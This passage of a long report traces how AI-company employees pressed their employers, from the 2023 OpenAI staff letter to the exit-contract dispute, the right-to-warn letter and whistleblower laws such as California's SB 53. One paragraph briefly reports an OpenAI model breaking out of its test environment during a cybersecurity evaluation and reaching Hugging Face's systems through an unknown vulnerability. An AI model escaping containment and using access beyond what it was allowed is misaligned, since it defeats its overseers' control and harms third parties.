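On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. Murati told a director that she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Shortly before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

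The staff letter appeared on Monday morning. Sutskever signed it after writing on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. That evening, the three independent directors still refused to resign. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Tuesday 21 November, the directors agreed to take Altman back.

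### What the staff demanded

The letter demanded that every current director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Taylor had been joint chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was a former Republican congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. Sutskever signed the letter while still a director, so he was demanding his own resignation.

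The employees complained about the directors' competence, writing that the board was "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* also describes how executives had urged the directors to resign and the board had then replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company". The signers did not ask for any change to OpenAI's products, its safety work or the speed of its research.

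The signatories did not fully commit to resigning. In the text printed in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, they wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them that there were positions for everyone. They were firmer in the next sentence, writing "We will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. An employee could sign this without having decided to leave, and the directors could not tell how many signatories had decided to.

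The number of signatures rose throughout Monday. Early reports put it at about 500, and the journalist Kara Swisher gave a figure of 505. By the afternoon it had passed 700. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. That is 97% of the workforce, compared with less than 5% for Google's Maven letter.

The staff did not get everything they asked for.

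| Demand | Outcome in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chair and the economist Larry Summers joined him; Hurd did not |
| Altman and Brockman return | Both got their jobs back, but neither regained a board seat at that point |

Altman also accepted an independent review of the events that had led to his dismissal.

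### Why the directors could not hold out

Management gives way when pL + R > C. This condition fits the case well, although the board had a charitable mission and so had to measure its losses in something other than money.

The directors at first had a low estimate of p, the chance of a walkout. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". By Monday there was good evidence that he was wrong. Pachocki and two other researchers had already resigned, and after Shear's appointment dozens more employees had reportedly announced that they would follow. Nearly everyone else had signed a public letter, so no signer would be leaving alone.

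Microsoft was offering to employ all of OpenAI's staff under their old leaders. People who resign in protest normally have to find other jobs, and a team that resigns together usually breaks up, but with this offer the staff could avoid both. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified in May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire them. Microsoft put the cost of bringing the team over at nearly $25 billion, almost twice what it had pledged to invest in OpenAI. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

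In testimony for the same trial, Toner said Microsoft's involvement had "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats that they would leave en masse" (reported in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*). She said it had also "changed the calculus" for the directors when they considered how best to serve the nonprofit's mission.

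Her second remark is about L, the loss if staff left. An ordinary board would consider the company's destruction the worst possible result. Toner had told executives that it could be consistent with the mission, and someone who thought OpenAI was being run dangerously might well accept its collapse if the work slowed down or moved into safer hands. But under Microsoft's offer, the same people would go on building the same technology at a far richer company, without a nonprofit board above them. If they left, the directors would lose their company without making AI development more cautious.

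OpenAI had no replacement workforce to reduce this loss. Its 23 remaining employees could not train a new model, and outsiders could not have learned the work in a few days. The directors' closest alternative was the merger with Anthropic, which would have supplied experienced researchers and new leaders. When that proposal failed, they had nobody else to run the company's research.

Because L was so large, p did not have to be high for the board to yield. Suppose the directors thought that losing everything to Microsoft would be ten times (an invented ratio) as bad for the mission as giving up their seats. A 10% chance of a mass departure would then have been enough to make them yield, even if refusing did no other damage.

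The board's refusal was also causing other damage (R in the condition). Customers were approaching Anthropic and another rival, Cohere, in case OpenAI stopped working properly, and investors were threatening to sue. The settlement lowered the cost of giving way (C). D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman did not immediately get a seat, and a review was promised, so the outgoing directors could hope that some of their concerns would still be considered after they left.

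### Investors, the share sale and pressure to sign

The letter was part of a wider campaign. Microsoft and other investors, among them Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global, had spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. Some investors considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, apparently to press the board into resigning, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Others discussed lawsuits, and Forbes reported a plan to have Microsoft withhold computing power, which OpenAI could not have gone without for long. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported that Toner later said one of the company's lawyers had tried to pressure her with what she considered an intimidation tactic.

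Employees had money at stake too. Thrive was about to lead a tender offer, in which staff could sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, Thrive was still preparing the sale on the assumption that Altman would return, although a newsletter edited by Abrams (2023) described it that day as "essentially dead". The sale went ahead after he returned. Employees who wanted to sell shares therefore had a strong reason to sign, whatever they thought of the board.

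Business Insider later reported that current and former employees had never wanted to work for Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic, and that they feared losing money by moving. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which summarised that report, described the letter as a way to get Altman back. If so, many of the threats were bluffs, but they still worked because the directors had to act on what they believed at the time.

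The letter demanded the same thing that the share sale depended on, so it is hard to say how many people signed for the money rather than out of sincere support. Sutskever, who also signed, said he had not been worried about his own shares.

Some employees may have signed because everyone else was doing so. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought that as the count rose, "signing it is just what an OpenAI employee does". Another pointed out that each new signature made OpenAI shares look less valuable to anyone who stayed behind, which gave the remaining staff more reason to sign. A forum thread is weak evidence of what people felt, but the second argument is sound. It describes an unusually strong version of the chain reaction in Granovetter's threshold model. Extra participants make joining most protests safer, and in this case they also made it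 more expensive not to sign.

Signing a letter like this usually carries a risk of reprisal, but at OpenAI, staff who doubted Altman also took a bigger risk by not signing. The managers, including Murati, had signed, and Altman would be running the company again if the letter succeeded. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Sutskever, too, came under growing pressure from staff that weekend to change sides. The 747 signatures are therefore good evidence that a walkout was possible, but they overstate how many employees had considered the board's case and rejected it.

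### How much the letter decided

The order of events suggests that the staff threat mattered a great deal. Investors, executives and Microsoft had pressed for Altman's return before the letter, and the board responded on Sunday by appointing Shear. It gave in two days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft had promised to hire them.

Sutskever's change of side alone does not explain why the board gave way. The other three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman still had a majority. On Monday night they were prepared to find out whether employees would really quit, according to a person who knew about the negotiations.

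The effects of the letter and Microsoft's offer are much harder to separate, because the two came within hours of each other. Without the offer, the directors could have expected many signers to stay, or to scatter among several employers. Microsoft would have gained only Altman, Brockman and a few colleagues if there had been no letter, and OpenAI would have carried on under Shear. Hetzner credits both, arguing that the threat of a brain drain ended the crisis and that Nadella's job guarantee forced the board to give way. Nadella wanted the staff to stay at OpenAI. According to The American Bazaar, he testified that he was "very worried that the employees were all going to leave en masse", because that would have hurt Microsoft as well.

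The letter was probably necessary, but it might have failed without a large company willing to spend billions of dollars on the signers. Staff who object to a safety decision will rarely have such a backer. Microsoft made its offer to protect a large investment, and it would have had no similar reason to help employees who wanted OpenAI to slow down.

Nobody knows how many people would have left. Altman told staff in a message OpenAI published on his return that "we didn't lose a single employee". Pachocki and the two researchers who had resigned with him came back.

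### Whether the letter cut against safety

If staff can overturn a board's decision, a board that exists to restrain management may be unable to do so when it matters. Because of the letter, three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats: Toner, McCauley and Sutskever. Sutskever left the company the following May. Any later director who considers dismissing Altman knows that the last attempt was reversed within a week and that most of the directors behind it lost their seats.

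It also removed Shear, a longtime advocate of a more cautious approach to AI. A person familiar with the board's thinking said he had won over the directors because he recognised the threats AI presents.

The choice of new directors further weakened the board's independence because the chief executive and the largest investor both had a say in who would oversee them. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others. Jurors also saw texts in which he and Altman discussed possible directors, Courthouse News reported.

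But it is less clear that the directors had dismissed Altman over safety. They mentioned only his lack of candour in their statement, and Lightcap wrote in his memo that safety practices were not the reason. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the decision had resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

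The summary has weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI wrote and published it, and no full report ever appeared. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that casts doubt on how thorough the review was. Many current and former employees told the reporters that the lack of disclosure had shocked them. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie".

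Candour also bears on safety, because part-time directors learn about safety problems mostly from executives. A board that cannot trust its chief executive cannot supervise his safety decisions. Toner testified that the board had no single reason for acting, but responded to a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She had earlier accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

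In one example from Farrow and Marantz, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman did not mention this during many hours of briefings, and McCauley found out when an employee took her aside after a meeting. The directors could reasonably be alarmed by the omission even if the release did no great harm.

Sutskever's memo also dealt with a safety procedure, but his deposition shows that some of his evidence was weak. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought of the safety board that reviewed new releases. The dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever got the story and the screenshots from Murati and had not asked Kwon about it. He testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and that he now realised he had not known Altman's position on it either.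 The memo named several other people who might have confirmed its claims, but he said it "didn't occur" to him to speak to some of them.

He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. WilmerHale likewise found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. The directors may still have been right about Altman, but as a result of these failings they had no well-documented case to show staff when the revolt began.

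The directors had also made it hard for staff to support them. Most employees had seen one sentence about candour and a memo saying that safety was not the issue, but not Sutskever's evidence. Nadella, whose company had billions of dollars at stake, said the board never gave him an explanation either, and called its conduct "amateur city". Staff who believed in OpenAI's mission could reasonably conclude that unknown directors were wrecking the organisation over a personal quarrel. Toner's remark about the company's destruction would have confirmed this for some of them.

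Sutskever is the best witness for this view, because he knew the case against Altman and signed anyway. He testified in May 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," he also told the court, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had a financial reason to save the company as well as a principled one. Even Shear, whom the board had chosen for his caution, welcomed the settlement as "the pathway that maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved", Fortune (2023) reported.

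More information might have changed some employees' minds, but Murati, who supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, still worked for Altman's return and signed the letter. In recorded testimony that jurors heard in 2026, she said that Altman had been "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her and others (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). She evidently thought that he was a flawed chief executive but that the company would collapse without him. Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

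On this evidence, the letter overrode the board's power to remove a chief executive it no longer trusted, which was OpenAI's main safeguard against a leader who ignored the mission. It did not block a particular safety measure, since the board had not proposed one. A board with a better-documented safety case might have kept more of the staff on its side, but employees could still have lost a great deal of money, and a large investor would still have been ready to hire them.

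In OpenAI's early years, employees had used the same leverage for a very different purpose. According to Farrow and Marantz, executives discussed a plan to raise money by getting national governments to bid against one another for the company's technology. Several employees talked about quitting, and OpenAI dropped the idea. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser, said losing staff always seemed to weigh more with Altman than the danger of causing a war between great powers. Brockman says the proposal was never serious. If Hedley's account is right, the prospect of a few resignations stopped a reckless plan that the formal safeguards had not yet addressed.

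OpenAI's leaders also knew that safety promises helped them keep such people. In 2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, which would work on controlling AI systems more capable than humans. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the *New Yorker* reporters that it received 1–2%. OpenAI disputes the claim that it reserved the better hardware for products. The company dissolved the team in 2024. The new board cannot be blamed for all of this, because the pledge came before the crisis and Murati reportedly told Leike that it had never been realistic.

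### How OpenAI's governance changed

The first new board had three members: Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Microsoft, which had learned of Altman's dismissal too late to object, gained a non-voting observer who could attend board meetings and see the same information as the directors.

In March 2024, after receiving WilmerHale's findings, the board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat. It added three directors with experience of running large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony, and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, and created a committee on its mission and strategy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

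The hotline addressed a weakness in how information reached the board. In 2023 worried executives had secretly passed screenshots to directors, and McCauley had learned of the release in India by chance. But directors who receive a report must still be willing to act against management, and after November 2023 they had good reason to expect a revolt if they did. Employees who wanted to take their concerns outside the company also faced OpenAI exit contracts that restricted what they could say after leaving.

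In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised again. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a 26% stake in the for-profit company, and Microsoft held about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. The foundation kept its oversight role, but all except one of its directors also sat on the company's board, which makes it less likely that one board would overrule the other. Summers resigned from the board the following month.

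Musk's lawsuit, which former OpenAI staff had supported with a court brief, could have undone much of this. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the founding mission and wanted the court to remove Altman from the leadership. The trial ended on 18 May 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury found Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Altman stayed in charge, and because the ruling was based on timing, the court did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

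## 2024 and 2025: exit contracts, the right-to-warn letter and whistleblower law

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher refused, and within weeks staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind demanded a general right to warn the public about dangerous AI. California has since made parts of that demand law.

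### How OpenAI's exit contracts worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity. Employees at technology start-ups generally consider vested equity theirs to keep, like salary they have already been paid.

People leaving OpenAI received a separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause that barred them from criticising the company for life. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, in an article quoted by Futurism, that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Current employees therefore had little chance of hearing about the terms from former ones.

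OpenAI's power to take back equity came from the founding documents of the holding company through which staff owned it. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a release, or the company could cancel their vested units. The documents also let OpenAI exclude people from tender offers. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so a former employee excluded from every tender offer could hold equity worth millions of dollars and be unable to sell it. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the departing employee had seven days to sign the exit papers.

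Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. By refusing to sign its exit contract, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kokotajlo estimated that this was about 85% of his family's wealth.

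### What OpenAI withdrew

Vox published Piper's first article on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman apologised in a post on X, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

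On 22 May Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on this. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers giving OpenAI power over former employees' equity. Altman had therefore approved the documents that made the threat possible, though he may not have read every clause. Executives answered questions about the contracts at a staff meeting the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

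On 23 May, OpenAI gave way and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement language from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from their existing promises, but not those whose clause was "mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)). In June it said that current and former staff could sell shares on the same terms.

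Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, although he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign. He acted alone, but his refusal gave the press a story that concerned every employee's shares. OpenAI risked a lot if its current staff began to doubt that they owned the equity they had earned, and it lost little by giving up a power it had never used.

The old contracts continued to discourage people from speaking. One former employee noticed that the release ended the ban on criticism but did not clearly allow anyone to mention that the ban had existed, and asked human resources for permission before discussing it. Former staff also still had ordinary confidentiality obligations to OpenAI.

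Anthropic, like OpenAI, had included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that the company was removing the terms and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns.

The same month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They said OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive rewards the law offers whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked Altman to show what had changed in the agreements, Press Herald (2024) reported.

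### The right-to-warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees published an open letter on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

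Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have few duties to share that information and strong financial reasons to keep it private. Until governments can supervise the companies properly, the signers wrote, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They asked developers to accept four principles.

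1. **No ban on criticism.** A company would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and it would not punish critics by interfering with vested equity. This would have outlawed OpenAI's old exit contract.
2. **An anonymous channel.** Current and former staff could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The process had to be "verifiably" anonymous, so that staff would not have to take management's word for it.
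3. **Open criticism.** Staff could discuss the risks of the company's technology in public as well as through official channels, provided that they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. **Protection as a last resort.** A company would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Once a proper anonymous channel existed, staff would have to use it first.

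The signers wanted companies to change how staff could object. They did not ask any company to change a product or slow its research. This made the letter easier for people with different views to sign, but left readers with little to judge. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers accused the company of recklessness without offering many details. The criticism is partly fair, since a specific allegation would have been more persuasive, but people bound by confidentiality agreements could not easily make one without taking the legal risk they wanted the companies to remove.

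### Why ordinary whistleblower law was not enough

Whistleblower laws protect workers from retaliation when they report wrongdoing or danger. The United States has a patchwork of these laws, and most cover reports of lawbreaking. An accountant who reports fraud to the authorities can cite the statute against it. But in 2024, an AI researcher who thought a new model could help people make a biological weapon usually had no such statute to cite, because the law did not require developers to test for this danger or to hold back a model that posed it.

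California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, had a general whistleblower law of this kind. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* contrasts it with New York's, which also protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses a similar standard but covers only government employees. Private-sector workers' federal protection comes mostly from laws written for particular industries and offences, such as those Congress passed after the Enron scandal and the 2008 financial crisis.

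Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, outsiders can hardly tell which account is true, and that uncertainty alone is enough to make colleagues cautious.

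### The companies' replies and the risk of leaks

OpenAI said in response to the right-to-warn letter that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to the anonymous hotline it had set up that March. Google declined to comment. Neither company adopted the four principles.

Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, made a more detailed objection on X. He supported some right to blow the whistle but thought the letter would let safety staff publish confidential information whenever they judged that they should. A description of a model's dangerous abilities could help someone misuse them, and technical details could help a rival or a foreign government copy the model. Achiam also expected product teams to stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers might later publish what they heard. Safety staff would then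 know less about the products they were supposed to check.

The signers had anticipated part of this. Their third principle protected trade secrets, and they accepted that staff should avoid "releasing confidential information unnecessarily". Under the fourth principle, a company could keep nearly all disclosures away from the public by setting up a reporting channel that employees trusted. The letter would have let staff go public immediately only at companies without one.

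But the letter left open who decides whether a process has failed. If the board considers an employee's concern and rejects it, the employee may think the process failed while the board thinks it worked. The same problem arises over what counts as confidential. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking information. He said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive, and that he had earlier angered management by sending the board a memo about weak security. An independent body with access to the document could have helped settle such a dispute. Under the letter's second principle, such a body would receive reports.

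### From the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53

The signers had asked companies to make voluntary commitments, but that summer employees also began to lobby for legislation. SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic harms, write safety plans and be able to shut a model down. It would also have protected employees and contractors who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, even if the company had complied with the law.

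OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set the rules. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote to California's leaders that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now resisting it. On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote in a personal capacity that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and that companies could feasibly test for those risks.

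Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts to advise the state. The group included Fei-Fei Li, the former chief scientist of Google Cloud, who had opposed the bill. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended whistleblower protection among other measures.

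Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, whose first version combined whistleblower protection with a plan for a public computing cluster. He later added rules on transparency. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments made in the legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and cut the highest civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

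The staff letter had failed to save SB 1047, and the employees were only one part of the coalition behind SB 53. But because of them, legislators arguing for the bill's whistleblower provisions could point to a company that had used equity to keep former employees quiet, and to people who had said so publicly.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They protect any employee who reports a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself. Staff can, for example, report a company to the state for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. It is unclear whether this group is limited to a small safety team or includes,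 say, everyone who works on information security. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

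This leaves out many reasonable fears. A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help does not qualify, however large it is. Hundreds of deaths that happen separately do not qualify either, which could exclude a chatbot that harms vulnerable users one at a time. LawAI also worries about the number, because nobody can calculate in advance whether a new kind of failure would injure 40 people or 60. An employee who has to make that estimate before reporting may decide to say nothing.

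Covered employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. Under the text published by FindLaw, the company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses.

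Anonymity may still be weak in practice. If only a dozen people are allowed to use the channel, management can often guess who wrote a report, and the law does not expressly forbid managers from trying to find out. The law also does not protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. It prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the listed authorities, but a clause that bans only public criticism would not break this rule.

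An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to intervene while the case continues. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This helps employees in disputes like the one over the dismissed OpenAI executive, where only the company knows exactly why it acted. But concerns about children's safety probably would not have met the definition of catastrophic risk, so she would have needed to show that she had reported a breach of law.

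The state can also impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of $500 million. Lawsuits are a greater deterrent because a researcher's lost salary and shares can be worth millions.

### The federal bills

Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, on 15 May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. His office cited AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the reason (Chuck Grassley's office, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill would protect staff who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal a model, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties.

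Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this would have had trouble showing that it threatened 50 lives or $1 billion, as California requires. Under the federal standard, the employee would have needed only reasonable grounds to believe the danger was substantial and specific.

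An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to federal court, where remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not use employment contracts to remove these rights or to force disputes into private arbitration. The table compares the bill and SB 53 with the right-to-warn signers' requests.

| Principle in the 2024 letter | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed |
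|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism | Protects reports to authorities from contractual bans, but not public criticism | The same, for a wider range of dangers |
| Anonymous channel | Required inside large developers; no independent expert body | Not required |
| Open criticism | No protection for speaking to the public | No protection for speaking to the public |
| Protection for publishing as a last resort | None | None |

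Congress has been slow to act. The Senate referred the bill to its labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and a tracker run by Legisletter shows no action since, although 22 whistleblower and AI groups had written to the labour committee's chairman to back the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their version also covers contractors. The amendment was still a proposal on 20 August 2026.

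In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combines whistleblower protection with rules on transparency and audits. It would also restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks its override of state laws would make it harmful on balance. In July the two representatives introduced the part of the draft on audits and transparency reports as a bill (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

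### Europe's rules and the companies' own policies

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. It covers contractors, former employees and job applicants, as well as relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation for a worker's report. Since 2 August 2026 it has also protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. That act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so an employee who thinks a company is ignoring a serious danger can often describe this as a breach of law.

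The directive also protects workers who disclose information publicly, including to the press, if official channels have not led to appropriate action within a set time, usually three months, or if there is good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. This is close to the last-resort protection in the right-to-warn letter, but the directive defines more clearly when a process has failed. However, it works through the national laws of member states, so a researcher employed in San Francisco may get little protection from it.

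Staff at Google DeepMind in London have different rights under Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. The act protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no one has broken a law. It also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected report, but reports to the press must meet stricter conditions to be protected.

These laws do not require companies to publish their internal procedures. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, largely because of the exit-contract scandal. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, assessed seven developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Without published policies, job applicants cannot compare employers' policies, and outsiders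 cannot check whether a company's reporting channel meets the standards that the right-to-warn signers set.

### Former OpenAI staff go to court

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company over its plan to remove its for-profit business from the nonprofit's control. NBC San Diego reported that the nonprofit would have become a separate organisation and investors' notes would have turned into ordinary shares. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI that spring, could reduce its contribution if the change did not happen by the end of the year.

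The twelve, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, argued that OpenAI had recruited them by promising that a nonprofit would put the mission ahead of profit, and that ending the nonprofit's control would betray the people who had joined on that basis. One signer, Todor Markov, had since moved to Anthropic. In a declaration reported by Fortune (2025), he accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew about the exit contracts.

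Four of the twelve had also signed the right-to-warn letter: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. These people had more freedom to object after they left than they had as employees, whereas Hirschman's theory treats leaving as the end of an employee's voice. OpenAI's retreat over its exit contracts in May 2024 helped make this freedom possible, because under the old contracts they could have lost their shares for filing such a brief.

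Less than two weeks later, a wider group published an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*, according to Fortune. The group included former OpenAI staff, Hinton, Russell and Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher whom Google had dismissed in 2021. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. Both had authority over the restructuring because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California, and state attorneys general supervise the use of charitable assets.

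In early May, the judge rejected the former employees' brief. She found that it contained factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before the court. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The company said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

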